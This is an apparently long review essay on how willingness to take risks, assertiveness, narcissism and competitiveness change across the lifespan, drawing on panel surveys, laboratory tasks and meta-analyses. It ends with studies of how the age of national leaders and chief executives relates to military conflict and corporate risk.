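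$$(\alpha + \pi) - (\alpha - \gamma) = \pi + \gamma = 0.21 - (-0.41) = 0.62$$

Cohort and period effects would have to total about 0.6 points per decade to produce both results, regardless of how ageing affects drivers. This assumes that the older people who stayed in the survey were typical.

Financial risk-taking shows the opposite discrepancy. People in their forties and fifties gave similar answers, but individual men's willingness to take financial risks fell by 0.28 points in ten years. (The article's text gives a change of only 0.049, but its table lists that number as the effect of age on the rate of change.) The financial crisis came in the middle of those ten years, so the fall could plausibly be a period effect. A single average for "risk" would also hide a difference in timing. Among people of different ages surveyed at the same time, willingness to take financial risks declines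 only slightly until about 55 and more steeply afterwards, whereas willingness to take risks in leisure drops most before 40.

Liu, Bagaïni and colleagues (2023), in *Life-Course Trajectories of Risk-Taking Propensity*, tested whether the decline extends beyond Germany by analysing 26 longitudinal samples with 187,733 respondents from 19 countries. Each sample had at least three rounds of interviews. They fitted the same statistical models to each sample before pooling the results, so that differences between samples could not come from differences in method. Willingness to take risks was lower at older ages on the general question and in all five areas they pooled (money, driving, leisure, work and health). The size of the decline varied considerably between areas and between samples.

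The pooled decline is less purely longitudinal than the design suggests. In Liu and colleagues' basic model, the only measure of time is a person's current age, so the slope for age mixes the change within each person with the differences between people of different ages. Those differences can strongly influence the result because they span several decades, while many respondents stayed in a panel for only a few years. This may be why driving shows a decline in the pooled analysis even though the German drivers' own answers rose.

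More than half of the 26 samples also come from a European survey of people aged 50 or older, and include answers to only one question, about money. These samples can't show how people change between the ages of 20 and 30, when general willingness to take risks falls most steeply in the German data.

### The gap between men and women

Women report less willingness to take risks than men in every area and at every age. On the general question, women score 0.81 points lower, nearly five times the average difference between people ten years apart in age. That would make the average woman of 20 about as willing to take risks as the average man in his late sixties.

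Men say they are more willing than women to take risks, and it is reasonable to describe the gap as roughly constant with age, since even the direction of any change varies with the method. Liu and colleagues found little support for the idea that young men are a special case, whose willingness starts far above women's and then falls faster. Dohmen and colleagues did find that men's willingness fell slightly faster, by an extra 0.001 standard deviations a year in Germany and 0.003 in the Netherlands. Over fifty years that comes to between 0.05 and 0.15, compared with a gap between the sexes of roughly half a standard deviation. In Schurer's analysis, women's willingness fell faster in early adulthood, by 0.6 standard deviations between 17 and 35, compared with 0.3 for men.

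The gap between men's and women's stated willingness to take risks is constant across ages, so it can't by itself explain why extra male deaths on German roads peak in the early twenties. Young men's behaviour must depend on something more specific than their general attitude to risk, such as rivalry, inexperience or how much they drive at night.

### Income, education and hardship

Schurer asked whether willingness to take risks changes with age in the same way for everyone. She divided the German panel into ten groups by year of birth and followed each from 2004 to 2012. The group born between 1950 and 1954, for example, covers roughly ages 50 to 62, and the group born five years earlier covers 55 to 67. She averaged the groups where their ages overlapped to estimate how willingness to take risks changes from age 17 to 80 without relying on any one generation.

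Willingness to take risks fell by around half a standard deviation up to about age 40, among rich and poor alike. After that, people in the poorest quarter by household income kept growing more cautious, while the middle groups levelled off and the richest quarter became slightly bolder until retirement. By 65 the gap between the richest and the poorest had reached about half a standard deviation, or 1.15 points on the scale. Education and occupation produced similar patterns. When Schurer allowed for cohort differences, the gap by income shrank to 0.4.

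This path seems to conflict with Dohmen and colleagues' finding that willingness to take risks declines in a straight line until about 65. Part of the reason may be that Schurer removed the influence of health, marriage and children, so her age path excludes any caution that comes from falling ill or having a family. Dohmen and colleagues deliberately left those changes in. Schurer also acknowledges that her result doesn't prove that poverty makes people cautious. People who were becoming more cautious for another reason, such as declining mental ability, may have earned less as a result.

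In *Propensity for Risk Taking Across the Life Span and Around the Globe* (2016), Mata, Josef and Hertwig analysed 147,118 responses from 77 countries in the World Values Survey. Respondents judged how closely they resembled a person who values adventure, risk and an exciting life. In the vast majority of countries, older people identified with this person less than younger people did. But in countries with more hardship, such as high infant mortality, people of all ages tended to be more willing to take risks, and their willingness declined less with age, possibly because hard conditions keep competition worthwhile for longer.

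Hardship therefore goes with a flatter decline when researchers compare countries, but poverty goes with a longer decline when they compare people within Germany. Both findings can be true, because poor and rich Germans live under the same government and share a health service, so comparing them can't capture the effect of living in a country where many infants die. The World Values Survey results are also cross-sectional, so in countries that grew rich quickly the slope may reflect differences between cohorts as much as ageing. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that the German slope applies everywhere.

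### Whether an answer means the same at 20 and at 70

In all these surveys, people may rate themselves against others of their own age. A man might choose 6 at 20 because he is more adventurous than his classmates, and 6 again at 70 because he is more adventurous than his friends, even if he has become far more cautious. If most people answer this way, the true fall in willingness to take risks is larger than the surveys suggest. If older people instead compared themselves with the young, or with their own youth, the surveys would overstate the fall. The Dutch survey leaves less room for either comparison because its statements are more concrete (one is that the respondent would never consider buying shares because they are too risky), and willingness falls with age there too.

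The word "risk" may also mean different things to people of different ages, and this explanation is harder to rule out. A student asked about risks may think of motorcycles, while a pensioner may think of standing on a chair to change a light bulb. Standing on a chair is also more dangerous at 70. Someone who has always accepted at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking a hip would now leave the bulb alone, and might give a lower number on the scale even though his attitude to danger had not changed.

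Dohmen and colleagues ran an experiment in which the odds and stakes were the same for everyone. In 2005, several hundred German adults chose between a 50% chance of 300 euros and a certain sum that rose from 0 to 190 euros, and one in seven received real money. Among men, self-rated willingness to take risks was 0.010 standard deviations lower for each additional year of age, and willingness to choose the lottery was 0.009 lower. Among women, the figures were 0.016 and 0.013. Josef and colleagues report from the same experiment that people aged 18 to 30 switched to the certain sum when it reached about 94 euros on average, while people over 70 switched at about 45 euros.

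This makes it unlikely that the decline in self-rated risk-taking is only a change in what people think of when they hear the word "risk". The evidence would be stronger if the people who rated themselves as bold were also the ones who chose the lottery, but the correlation between the two measures was only 0.24, so they could decline at similar rates for different reasons.

Older people might also avoid risks because they have less time to recover from a loss. The age pattern barely changed when Dohmen and colleagues adjusted for how often people thought about the future one, five and ten years ahead.

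Selection is a more serious problem at the oldest ages. If reckless people die earlier, the survivors at 80 will be more cautious on average than their generation was at 40, even if none of them has changed. Josef and colleagues suspect this effect because individuals' answers were fairly stable after about 60, while successive age groups still differed. If they are right, cross-sectional studies exaggerate how cautious people become in old age. Early deaths are much less likely to explain the fall in the twenties, because few people die at that age and the same individuals' answers fell as they grew older.

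## Risk-taking in laboratory tasks

Across laboratory studies as a whole, the difference in risk-taking between young and old people is close to zero. Older people did turn down more gambles in the German lottery experiment that Dohmen and colleagues ran alongside their survey, as we would expect if ageing makes people more cautious.

### Stated odds and learned odds

In the simplest tasks, which psychologists call *decisions from description*, participants are told the odds. A participant chooses, for example, between a sure 5 euros and an even chance of 12 euros or nothing. The gamble pays 6 euros on average, so anyone who takes the 5 gives up an average of one euro to avoid uncertainty. According to *Aging and wisdom*, critics consider such choices unrealistic because people are rarely told the odds in everyday life.

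In a *decision from experience*, participants learn the odds only from the outcomes of their choices. In one such task, from *Valence biases in reinforcement learning shift across adolescence and modulate subsequent memory* (Rosenbaum, Grassie and colleagues, 2022), people chose repeatedly between "point machines". One machine always paid 20 points, and another paid 0 or 40 with equal probability. Both paid 20 on average, so neither choice was a mistake.

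In such a task, the way a player learns can look like a taste for risk. In the model that Rosenbaum and colleagues preferred, a player holds an estimate *V* of what a machine is worth and moves it part of the way towards each new payout *r*:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

The step size α takes one value, α⁺, after a pleasant surprise and another, α⁻, after a disappointment. For the machine that pays 0 or 40, the estimate stops drifting when the average step up equals the average step down:

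$$\alpha^{+}(40 - V) = \alpha^{-}V, \qquad \text{so } V = \frac{40\,\alpha^{+}}{\alpha^{+}+\alpha^{-}}$$

If the two step sizes are equal, *V* settles around 20 and the machines seem equally good. If disappointments move *V* twice as far as pleasant surprises do, it settles around 13, so the player prefers the sure 20 and looks cautious.

### Younger and older adults

*Age differences in risky choice* (Mata, Josef and colleagues, 2011) pooled 29 comparisons of younger and older adults. The 4,093 participants averaged 28 years of age in the younger groups and 69 in the older ones. The researchers excluded questionnaires because they wanted to measure behaviour rather than beliefs about age and risk. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, where a positive number means that older adults took more risk.

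| Task | Odds | Older minus younger |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa Gambling Task (cards from four decks) | Learned | +0.28 |
| Investing in two stocks and a bond | Learned | +0.46 |
| Pumping up a balloon | Learned | −0.38 |
| Sure amount or gamble | Stated | −0.03 |
| Blackjack | Stated | −0.07 |
| Cambridge Gambling Task (betting on where a token is) | Stated | +0.47 |

Older adults therefore appear to take more risks in the card game and fewer in the balloon task. Slower learning could produce both results. Two of the four decks are attractive at first but lose money in the long run, so players do better as they learn to avoid them. In the balloon task, each pump adds money but may burst the balloon, which loses everything earned on it. Most people stop much too early at first and earn more as they learn to keep pumping. A slow learner keeps drawing from the bad decks, which counts as risk-seeking,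 and keeps stopping early on the balloons, which counts as caution.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The balloon result comes from two studies with a total of 196 people. The published margin of error, about 0.07 either way, is far too small for that many participants. The standard formula gives about 0.28, though the difference is still distinguishable from zero. Mata and colleagues also calculated that over 90% of the individual studies were too small to reliably detect an effect of the size they found. Slower learning can't explain the result on the Cambridge task, because participants are told the odds. The less likely bet in that task offers a larger prize, and Mata and colleagues suggest that some older people simply went for the largest one.

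A later synthesis, *Aging and Economic Preferences* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2023), had nearly ten times as many participants. It combined 193 results on risk tasks involving money, from 39,832 people, and found a correlation of −0.02 between age and risk-taking (95% interval −0.06 to 0.02). If that correlation came from comparing equal-sized groups of younger and older people, a randomly chosen younger person would take more risk than a randomly chosen older one about 51% of the time. The researchers had decided that a correlation weaker than 0.1 would be too small to matter, and the whole interval is within that limit.

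Of the eight theories of ageing in one overview that make a prediction about risk, six predict that risk-taking declines and two allow a change in either direction. Results from laboratory tasks only weakly support those six. In tasks where people could only win, older adults took slightly fewer risks (a correlation of −0.06 between age and risk-taking, with an interval from −0.11 to −0.02).

Bagaïni and colleagues found no reliable difference between tasks with stated odds and tasks with learned odds, and they conclude that their results reject theories in which learning plays a strong role. That conclusion goes too far, because the 2011 explanation predicts that older people take more risks in some learning tasks and fewer in others. An average over all these tasks would be near zero even if the explanation were right.

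Some large studies do find that risk-taking in tasks declines with age. *Heterogeneity in Risk-Taking During the COVID-19 Pandemic* cites research by Falk and colleagues in which older participants were substantially less tolerant of risk, both in a sequence of lottery choices and in their answers to the general survey question. The findings may conflict because the studies recruited different kinds of participants. A seventy-five-year-old who volunteers for a psychology experiment may be healthier and more adventurous than most people of that age, whereas Dohmen and colleagues recruited adults from the wider population. Published studies often omit details such as education, so the synthesis could not test such explanations.

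### Mistakes that look like preferences

Some participants misread the options, lose concentration or press the wrong key. In *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022) tested whether such errors could explain why some studies link cognitive ability to risk-taking. They combined 62 results from 30 studies and found no credible association between cognitive ability and dislike of risk. The apparent links came from tasks in which random choices look like a particular attitude to risk.

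In a hypothetical task, each of ten rows offers a choice between the same gamble, an even chance of 12 euros or nothing, and a sure amount that rises by 1 euro per row, from 1 to 10. A cautious woman who values the gamble at 3.50 euros takes it only in the first three rows. A man who tosses a coin for every row takes it five times on average, so he looks bolder than she does, although his choices express no preference. If the sure amounts stopped at 5 euros, she would still gamble three times, but he would gamble 2.5 times on average and look more cautious.

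Random errors can also hide a real difference. Suppose younger people value this gamble at 4.50 euros and never make mistakes, so they take it in four of the ten rows. Older people value it at only 3.50 euros, but in half of the rows they choose at random. They take the gamble in

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 5 = 4$$

rows on average, exactly as often as the young. The older group is more cautious, yet the task shows no difference.

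The 2022 meta-analysis was about cognitive ability rather than age. But working memory and learning speed decline on average in later life, so the same problem can arise in studies of ageing. An experimenter can reduce it by repeating choices to see how consistent people are, or by including rows in which one option is plainly better. Without either check, the experimenter can't tell an unchanged taste for risk from a changed taste combined with more errors.

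### One group of people, many measures

Questionnaires and tasks might give different results because different people took part in each. Tisdall, Frey and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Convergence of Age Differences in Risk Preference, Impulsivity, and Self-Control* by giving the same 148 healthy volunteers, aged 16 to 81, a large set of measures. The volunteers filled in questionnaires, gave saliva for testosterone tests and had brain scans. They also pumped balloons, chose whether to accept gambles that could win or lose money, and decided between smaller payments soon and larger ones later. Up to three acquaintances described each volunteer.

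The researchers registered their plan in advance, then ran 480 regressions relating age to each of 15 outcomes with all 32 combinations of five control variables (sex, education, numeracy, working memory and testosterone). This guards against reporting only the combination with the most striking result. Age had a significant negative effect in 272 regressions, a significant positive effect in 20 and no significant effect in 188. When the researchers shuffled the ages at random 500 times, no shuffled data set produced as many significant results as the real one.

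Those totals hide differences between kinds of measure, because over half of the regressions used questionnaire scores. Older volunteers described themselves as less willing to take risks, less impulsive and more self-controlled. Age made almost no difference to their choices about gambles and delayed payments. In the balloon task, about half of the regressions showed older people taking more risk, the opposite of the 2011 result, and the other half showed no effect. Most of the regressions that found an effect did not control for working memory, so weaker memory may explain part of the apparent increase in risk-taking.

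Acquaintances also described older volunteers as less impulsive and better at self-control, which helps to answer the objection that older people merely think of themselves as cautious. However, Tisdall and colleagues do not list the separate rating of risk-taking among the effects that held up in the regressions. To check whether the acquaintances were repeating a stereotype about old age, the researchers compared volunteers' answers with descriptions of somebody else. These matched much less well than descriptions of the volunteers themselves, so the acquaintances evidently knew something about the volunteers beyond their age.

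Testosterone correlated with the questionnaire scores, at about 0.22 on average, but not with choices in the tasks. Since men have far more testosterone than women and also report more willingness to take risks, that correlation may partly reflect sex. Controlling for testosterone left the age pattern much the same. In the scanner, older people showed weaker responses during the balloon task in two brain regions, one associated with expecting rewards and the other with expecting losses. Neither response was linked to how far people pumped the balloon, so the scans don't explain the behaviour.

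The study has limits. It was cross-sectional, and it paid participants according to performance only on the tasks. The gambles varied the sums that people could win or lose but not the odds, so the study may have missed an age difference that appears when people choose between a certain sum and an uncertain one.

### Teenagers who report risks and avoid them

Self-reports and task choices also conflict in young people. Rosenbaum and colleagues tested 62 people aged 8 to 27 with their point machines, then gave them a questionnaire about risks in everyday life. Self-reported risk-taking rose until about age 15 and then fell, whereas choices of the uncertain machine fell until about age 16 and then rose. Under the model, the pattern in choices comes from learning, because disappointments affected adolescents' estimates more than those of children or adults. The correlation between participants'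 questionnaire scores and their choices was −0.12, indistinguishable from zero.

The dip in the task is weak evidence because only 62 people took part, and other studies found a different pattern. The review *Heightened adolescent risk-taking?* reports that in the first meta-analysis of such experiments, adolescents took more risks than adults but no more than children. *Internal uncertainty impacts social information use in risky choice across adolescence* likewise found that risky choices fell with age, with no peak in the teens. *Do adolescents always take more risks than adults?* describes three earlier studies in which adolescents were bolder or more tolerant of uncertainty than adults when they had to learn the odds. Differences were smaller or less consistent when the experimenter stated the odds. Risk-taking in the laboratory may therefore fall between childhood and the twenties,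 which a comparison of 28-year-olds with 69-year-olds would miss.

The structure of the task may explain why Rosenbaum and colleagues found no adolescent peak. Their uncertain machine paid nothing half the time, so players soon learned what could go wrong. Dangerous driving usually ends well. If a manoeuvre causes a crash once in a hundred attempts, about 60% of drivers who try it fifty times will never have crashed, and it will seem safe from their own experience. Rosenbaum and colleagues cite a study in which adolescents gave rare outcomes even less weight than adults did. This would make adolescents bold on the road, but not with a machine that pays nothing half the time.

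### Which measure to trust

Laboratory tasks have the advantage of recording people's choices rather than their descriptions of themselves. A man who never takes risks can still call himself adventurous, but he has to take the gamble to win 12 euros. This advantage is often smaller in practice, because only 28% of the studies in the 2011 meta-analysis paid people according to their choices.

The argument for questionnaires is that their results are more consistent with one another than those of tasks. In the 2025 analysis of 358 measures, Bagaïni and colleagues found that questions about willingness to take risks had an average correlation of 0.41 with one another, even though they covered areas as different as health, work and gambling. Tasks had an average correlation of only 0.20 with other tasks, although nearly all of them were about money. People can draw on years of memories to answer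 a question, while a task samples a few minutes of behaviour in an unfamiliar setting. However, the agreement between questions is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who think of themselves as bold may give bold answers to all of them, whether or not they act that way.

*Measuring Risk Preference* (Bagaïni, 2023) describes a further weakness of tasks, called the *reliability paradox*. Experimenters like tasks that produce the same effect in nearly everyone, such as more gambling when the prize goes up. But if everyone responds alike, their scores differ little, so the task ranks people poorly.

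Noise of this kind explains only part of the disagreement. If a typical question and a typical task measured exactly the same disposition, with reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25, their correlation would be

$$\sqrt{0.61 \times 0.25} \approx 0.39$$

Bagaïni and colleagues found correlations of around 0.1 or lower between different kinds of measure. Differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. Questions and tasks therefore seem to capture largely different things.

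The same calculation narrows the gap between surveys and tasks in how risk-taking changes with age. The smallest estimate from the German panel, a fall of 0.07 standard deviations per decade, equals a correlation of about −0.12 in a population whose ages have a standard deviation of 17 years. A task that measured the same disposition with the usual amount of noise would show a correlation of about −0.08. That is close to the −0.06 for gambles in which people can only win, but stronger than the −0.02 for all tasks together. The gap is wider for the larger survey estimates.

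The best way to choose between the measures would be to test which best predicts later hospital visits, investments or arrests. Some self-report measures have passed such tests, but Bagaïni and colleagues note that these studies are scarce. For now, questionnaires are the better guide to how people differ in their general attitude to risk, while tasks are more useful for studying how they choose between small sums of money in a laboratory.

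The claim that ageing reduces risk-taking is therefore too broad. The evidence supports a decline with age in how willing adults say they are to take risks, and a slight decline in their willingness to take gambles that offer gains without losses, but not a general decline in financial risk-taking. The tasks also can't show that older people remain as willing as the young to speed or fight, because hardly any involve physical danger or a rival. Bagaïni argues that theories of ageing are too vague to be proved wrong because they seldom specify which kind of measure their predictions apply to. For example, a theory that rewards become less appealing with age should specify whether a 70-year-old woman will drive more slowly, call herself cautious or refuse an even chance of winning 12 euros.

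## Status-seeking across adulthood, and the conduct of ageing leaders

Personality questionnaires and competition experiments measure people's interest in outranking others more directly than risk tasks do, and neither method shows a general decline with age. People grow more assertive until middle age, and in one experiment willingness to compete peaked at around fifty. The evidence on people who already hold high rank, such as presidents and chief executives, is more mixed and harder to interpret.

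### Assertiveness and narcissism

*Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course* (Roberts, Walton and Viechtbauer, 2006) pooled 92 longitudinal samples and divided extraversion into *social vitality*, which is close to sociability, and *social dominance*, or assertiveness and confidence with other people. Social vitality rose in adolescence and fell in old age. Social dominance also rose, mostly between the ages of 20 and 40, when violent offending falls. It levelled off after middle age, according to *Within-Trait Heterogeneity in Age Group Differences in Personality Domains and Facets*.

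A woman who learns to speak up in meetings will score higher on social dominance at 35 than she did at 22, without intimidating anyone. Social dominance scores can therefore rise with age while violence falls. The rise is harder to reconcile with the idea that people gradually withdraw from contests for influence, because assertive people are the most likely to take part in them.

Replication Index's *The black box of meta analysis personality change* (2019) compares the 2006 analysis to a bundle of risky debts mistaken for a safe asset, and warns that the studies it pooled may not hold up to close inspection. However, other researchers have found change in the same direction. In a study by Terracciano and colleagues, described in *Within-Trait Heterogeneity*, people became more assertive and less eager for excitement over time. Older people in that study also scored lower than younger ones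 on achievement striving. That difference was cross-sectional, so it may reflect when people were born, but a person could well become more assertive with age while caring less about achievement.

Narcissism questionnaires come closer to measuring the wish for rank, because they include questions about craving admiration and deserving special treatment. *Development of Narcissism Across the Life Span* (Orth, Krauss and Back, 2024) pooled 51 longitudinal samples with 37,247 participants. It distinguished *agentic* narcissism (a need for admiration, a sense of superiority, a drive to lead), which resembles status-seeking, from *antagonistic* narcissism (arrogance, entitlement, a readiness to exploit people), which is closer to dominance. It also examined *neurotic* narcissism (shame and oversensitivity), which has less to do with rank.

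Between the ages of 8 and 77, agentic narcissism fell by an estimated 0.28 standard deviations and antagonistic narcissism by 0.41. These declines average about 0.04 and 0.06 per decade, slightly less than the smallest estimated decline in willingness to take risks in the German panel. The figures exclude clinical samples, in which narcissism fell much faster. Patients often join a study when their symptoms are at their worst, so many would improve even if ageing had no effect.

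The totals are also much less certain than they look. They come from an average yearly change added up over 69 years, and the same addition applies to the margin of error. For agentic narcissism the yearly estimate was −0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.028 to 0.021. Over the whole span, the ends of that interval are

$$69 \times (-0.028) \approx -1.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 69 \times 0.021 \approx +1.4$$

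The pooled data are therefore compatible with either a very large fall or a very large rise. Orth and colleagues reply that they wanted the best available estimate, rather than a test of whether the change differs from zero. That is a reasonable aim, but the direction of change remains unproven.

Individual studies disagree as well. Orth and colleagues describe a large study in which entitlement fell by about 0.75 standard deviations between ages 18 and 74, and another in which former college students' narcissism had fallen by about 0.80 standard deviations by age 41, though their scores on the leadership part of the questionnaire fell less. Two German cohorts showed no change in agentic narcissism between 19 and 30. In other samples, aged 13 to 77, wilfulness (related to antagonistic narcissism) fell slightly while autonomy (related to agentic narcissism) rose. Entitlement therefore seems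 to decline more reliably than the wish to lead.

Men are somewhat more narcissistic than women, by 0.26 standard deviations, and the gap is widest for entitlement and exploitation. But Orth and colleagues found no sign that narcissism changes at a different rate in men than in women. This matches the survey results on risk, in which young men started higher than young women but did not clearly fall faster with age.

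### Choosing to compete

Economists measure competitiveness by offering people a choice of how to earn money. In *Competitiveness across the Life Span*, Mayr, Wozniak and colleagues (2011) asked 543 people aged 25 to 75 to do mental arithmetic. Participants could choose to earn 25 cents for every problem they solved, or 50 cents per problem if they beat a randomly selected opponent and nothing if they didn't. According to CBS News, they played one round under each scheme before choosing.

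Someone who solves *n* problems and wins with probability *p* earns more on average by competing if

$$0.50\,n\,p > 0.25\,n, \qquad\text{that is, if } p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A player of average ability who cares only about average earnings should therefore be roughly indifferent. The choice also depends on confidence, attitude to risk and how much the player enjoys or dreads a contest.

Willingness to compete increased with age until about 50 and then dropped. Nearly 70% of men aged 45 to 54 chose to compete. Men competed more than women at every age, and neither actual performance nor confidence explained the differences by age or sex. A growing willingness to take risks is unlikely to explain the rise, because people's stated willingness to take risks falls over much of this period.

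The peak at 50 might still reflect generation rather than age, because Mayr and colleagues tested each person only once. According to a British Psychological Society (BPS) summary, the researchers saw no reason why people in their fifties would have had a more competitive upbringing than people in their thirties. The thirty-year-olds had grown up during a long economic downturn, which could just as easily have made them more competitive.

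The peak also appears in only one of the three experiments of this kind that *Aging and wisdom* reviews. Willingness to compete did not differ significantly with age in the other two, by Charness and Villeval and by Sproten and Schwieren (*Age differences in the reaction to incentives*, 2012). None of the three found that older people performed worse in competition. The shape of the curve is therefore unsettled, but no experiment in the review found the steady decline from youth that Mayr and colleagues had expected from theories of ageing.

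Researchers also disagree about what the choice to compete measures. *Gender differences in willingness to compete* (Buser, 2025) reviews the debate, which began with a similar game in which 73% of male students and 35% of female students chose to compete. About a quarter of that gap disappeared when the researchers accounted for how highly the students thought they ranked, and more than half disappeared when they also accounted for the students' choices in a similar bet that involved no further performance. Some economists conclude that a separate taste for competition explains none of the gap between the sexes. An age difference could have the same causes, but researchers have examined it far less closely.

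Buser nevertheless concludes that competitiveness is a trait in its own right. In a representative Dutch sample, people's answers to the question "How competitive do you consider yourself to be?" predicted whether they chose to compete for money in an experiment held a year apart from the survey. Their answers four years apart correlated at 0.58. Later work in the same panel separated enjoyment of competition from the need to win. Enjoyment was most strongly associated with traits such as extraversion and confidence, whereas the need to win was associated with narcissism, vengefulness and a tendency to manipulate people. The choice in the experiment reflects both. A woman might therefore enter as many contests at 55 as at 25 because she still enjoys them, even though she no longer feels a need to win.

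Most of the research on age that Buser lists finds men more competitive than women throughout adulthood. It includes a European survey of more than 25,000 people and a survey of 62 countries. In villages in Malawi and in a smaller American sample, however, the gap disappeared after the age of 50, because older women were much more willing to compete than younger ones. A decline with age is evidently not inevitable for women. Having children does not seem to cause one either. Mothers in the United States and the United Arab Emirates competed less than other women, but Dutch panel data suggest that less competitive women were more likely to become mothers.

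These contests have low stakes and involve little confrontation. In the usual design, winning takes nothing from the opponent, whose score comes from an earlier round, and there is no audience. A man of 50 can accept an arithmetic contest even if he has lost all interest in staring down a stranger outside a bar.

### From dominance to prestige

As people age, they become less entitled and more assertive, which suggests that they stop intimidating others into giving way and start earning their respect. This fits research cited in *Leader age and international conflict* (Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager, 2024), which found that in everyday quarrels older adults were less likely to yell or call people names, and more likely to favour withdrawing.

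But this is evidence only that people give up dominance as a route to rank, not that they take up prestige instead. Someone who stops shouting may have started to rely on skill, or may no longer care who wins. Cheng and colleagues found that dominance and prestige are nearly unrelated across individuals, so there is no particular reason to expect one to rise when the other falls.

Prestige can also grow without anyone seeking it. A surgeon of 55 has done thousands more operations than she had at 30, and younger colleagues copy her technique because she has had time to become good at her job. Her prestige has risen even if she wants admiration less than she used to. A study that found more prestige among older people would therefore show that their rank had changed, but not necessarily how they pursue it.

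Spisak (2012), in *The General Age of Leadership*, argues that the opposite happens among successful people. Rising in both age and status, he argues, encourages dominant strategies because the person now has a rank to protect. He claims that this pattern extends from modern societies to Old World monkeys. Both accounts can be true if they concern different people. Most men never hold much rank and may become less combative as they age, while the few at the top become readier to use force or intimidation against challengers.

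A shift from dominance to prestige with age is a plausible reading of several separate trends, but the evidence for it is indirect and weak. To establish a general shift, researchers would have to follow people for decades and repeatedly ask their colleagues or neighbours how much they fear and how much they admire each person. Questionnaires about one's own assertiveness can't replace these ratings, because dominance and prestige both depend on how other people respond.

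### Heads of government and war

Horowitz, McDermott and Stam (2005), in *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, examined more than 100,000 pairings of states between 1875 and 2002 for *militarised disputes*, in which one state threatens or uses military force against another. Older leaders were more likely both to start such disputes and to escalate them, which suggests that ageing does not reduce everyone's willingness to use force.

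The relative risk of conflict increased most with a leader's age in intermediate regimes, which are neither full democracies nor full autocracies. It also increased with age in democracies, but it fell in *personalist* regimes, where one ruler holds power with few institutions to restrain him. This exception may be significant because a ruler's own disposition has the most influence on policy in personalist regimes. But young personalist rulers may also have seized power recently and violently, which would make them unusual for reasons other than youth.

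The main difficulty with any such comparison is that countries do not choose leaders at random. Bertoli and colleagues point out that voters may prefer an older leader when they expect a war. Spisak's experiments provide some support for this. People preferred older-looking faces when choosing a leader for a conflict between groups, and making the faces of US presidential candidates look older or younger affected which candidates people preferred.

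An invented example shows how strongly such a preference could distort the record. Suppose older leaders are a quarter less likely than younger ones to start a dispute, in safe and dangerous years alike, but that countries tend to choose them when danger is near:

| | Safe years | Dangerous years | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger leaders | 28 disputes in 700 years (4%) | 60 in 300 (20%) | 88 in 1,000 (8.8%) |
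| Older leaders | 9 disputes in 300 years (3%) | 105 in 700 (15%) | 114 in 1,000 (11.4%) |

Older leaders start disputes less often than younger leaders, both in years when disputes are likely and in years when they are less likely. Over all years, though, they start about 30% more disputes, because they spend most of their time in office when disputes are likely.

To avoid this problem, Bertoli and colleagues used a *regression discontinuity design*. They ordered elections between candidates of very different ages by the older candidate's margin of victory or defeat. Countries that elect an older candidate by a landslide may differ greatly from those that reject one by a landslide. But a result decided by a fraction of a percentage point is close to a coin toss, so countries where the older candidate narrowly won should have faced much the same dangers beforehand as countries where he narrowly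 lost. Any sharp difference in later conflict between the two groups is then probably due to who won.

Countries in which the older candidate barely won were much less likely to engage in military conflict. The estimated effect was larger in well-established democracies and in presidential systems where the president's party controlled the legislature, presumably leaving the president freer to act. One would expect this pattern if the leader's own choices were responsible.

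This design gives better evidence about the effect of choosing one leader over another than the comparison of all leaders does. Like any cross-sectional comparison, though, it can't separate the effects of ageing from those of birth cohort, because two candidates in the same election differ in year of birth by as much as they differ in age. Horowitz and Stam (2012), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, propose that early experiences, especially military service, shape how leaders act in office. A candidate who was 70 in 1980 had been of fighting age in the Second World War, whereas one who was 45 had been a child. A difference in their willingness to go to war could come from that history rather than from ageing.

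Candidates who tie may also differ in more than age. If voters dislike old candidates, a 75-year-old who draws level with a 45-year-old must have something else in his favour, such as long experience or a calmer manner. The effect attributed to age would then be partly due to those qualities. *Seeing like a district* lists many studies that apply close-election designs to leaders' gender and party, and the same problem arises whenever the trait being studied wins or loses votes.

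Historical examples are weak evidence of how age affects leaders' conduct. Bertoli and colleagues mention Alexander the Great and Napoleon as young conquerors, but such a list leaves out the young kings who stayed at home. They also describe how the Austrian emperor Franz Josef, at 23, broke with Russia against the advice of the 80-year-old Metternich. At 83, he went to war. Bertoli and colleagues trace that war back to his early blunder, but it could equally be an example of an old leader making a much bigger one.

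### Chief executives

Studies of chief executives agree more with one another. In *CEO age and the riskiness of corporate policies* (2014), Serfling found that the share prices of companies with older chief executives fluctuate less. Older chiefs spend less on research and development, run more diversified businesses and make more acquisitions outside their main line of business. They also keep *operating leverage* low, so a smaller share of their companies' costs is fixed. Suppose a company has sales of 100 and costs of 90, and its sales fall by 10%. If all its costs are fixed, its profit disappears, but if costs fall in step with sales, its profit only drops from 10 to 9.

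A diversifying acquisition lowers risk because two businesses seldom have bad years at exactly the same time. If they are equally large and equally volatile, with volatility σ and a correlation ρ between their returns, the volatility of the combined company is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

Lower corporate risk is poor evidence that a chief executive wants less rank, because he can reduce risk by buying an unrelated company. If two firms of equal size each have a volatility of 40% and their returns have a correlation of 0.2, the combined firm has a volatility of about 31%. The chief executive who buys the other firm becomes more cautious in the economist's sense, but he also runs a company twice the size, with more subordinates and probably more standing among other chief executives.

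*CEO Age, Risk Incentives, and Hedging Strategy*, a study of how companies protect themselves against price changes, cites Yim (2013), Jenter and Lewellen (2015) and Serfling as evidence that a chief executive's age is related to corporate policy and risk. This relationship could exist even if older people don't find risk more unpleasant. For example, even a bold chief executive who will retire in three years has reason to refuse a research project that will cost money for six years before it earns anything, because they would report only the costs and a successor would take credit for the product.

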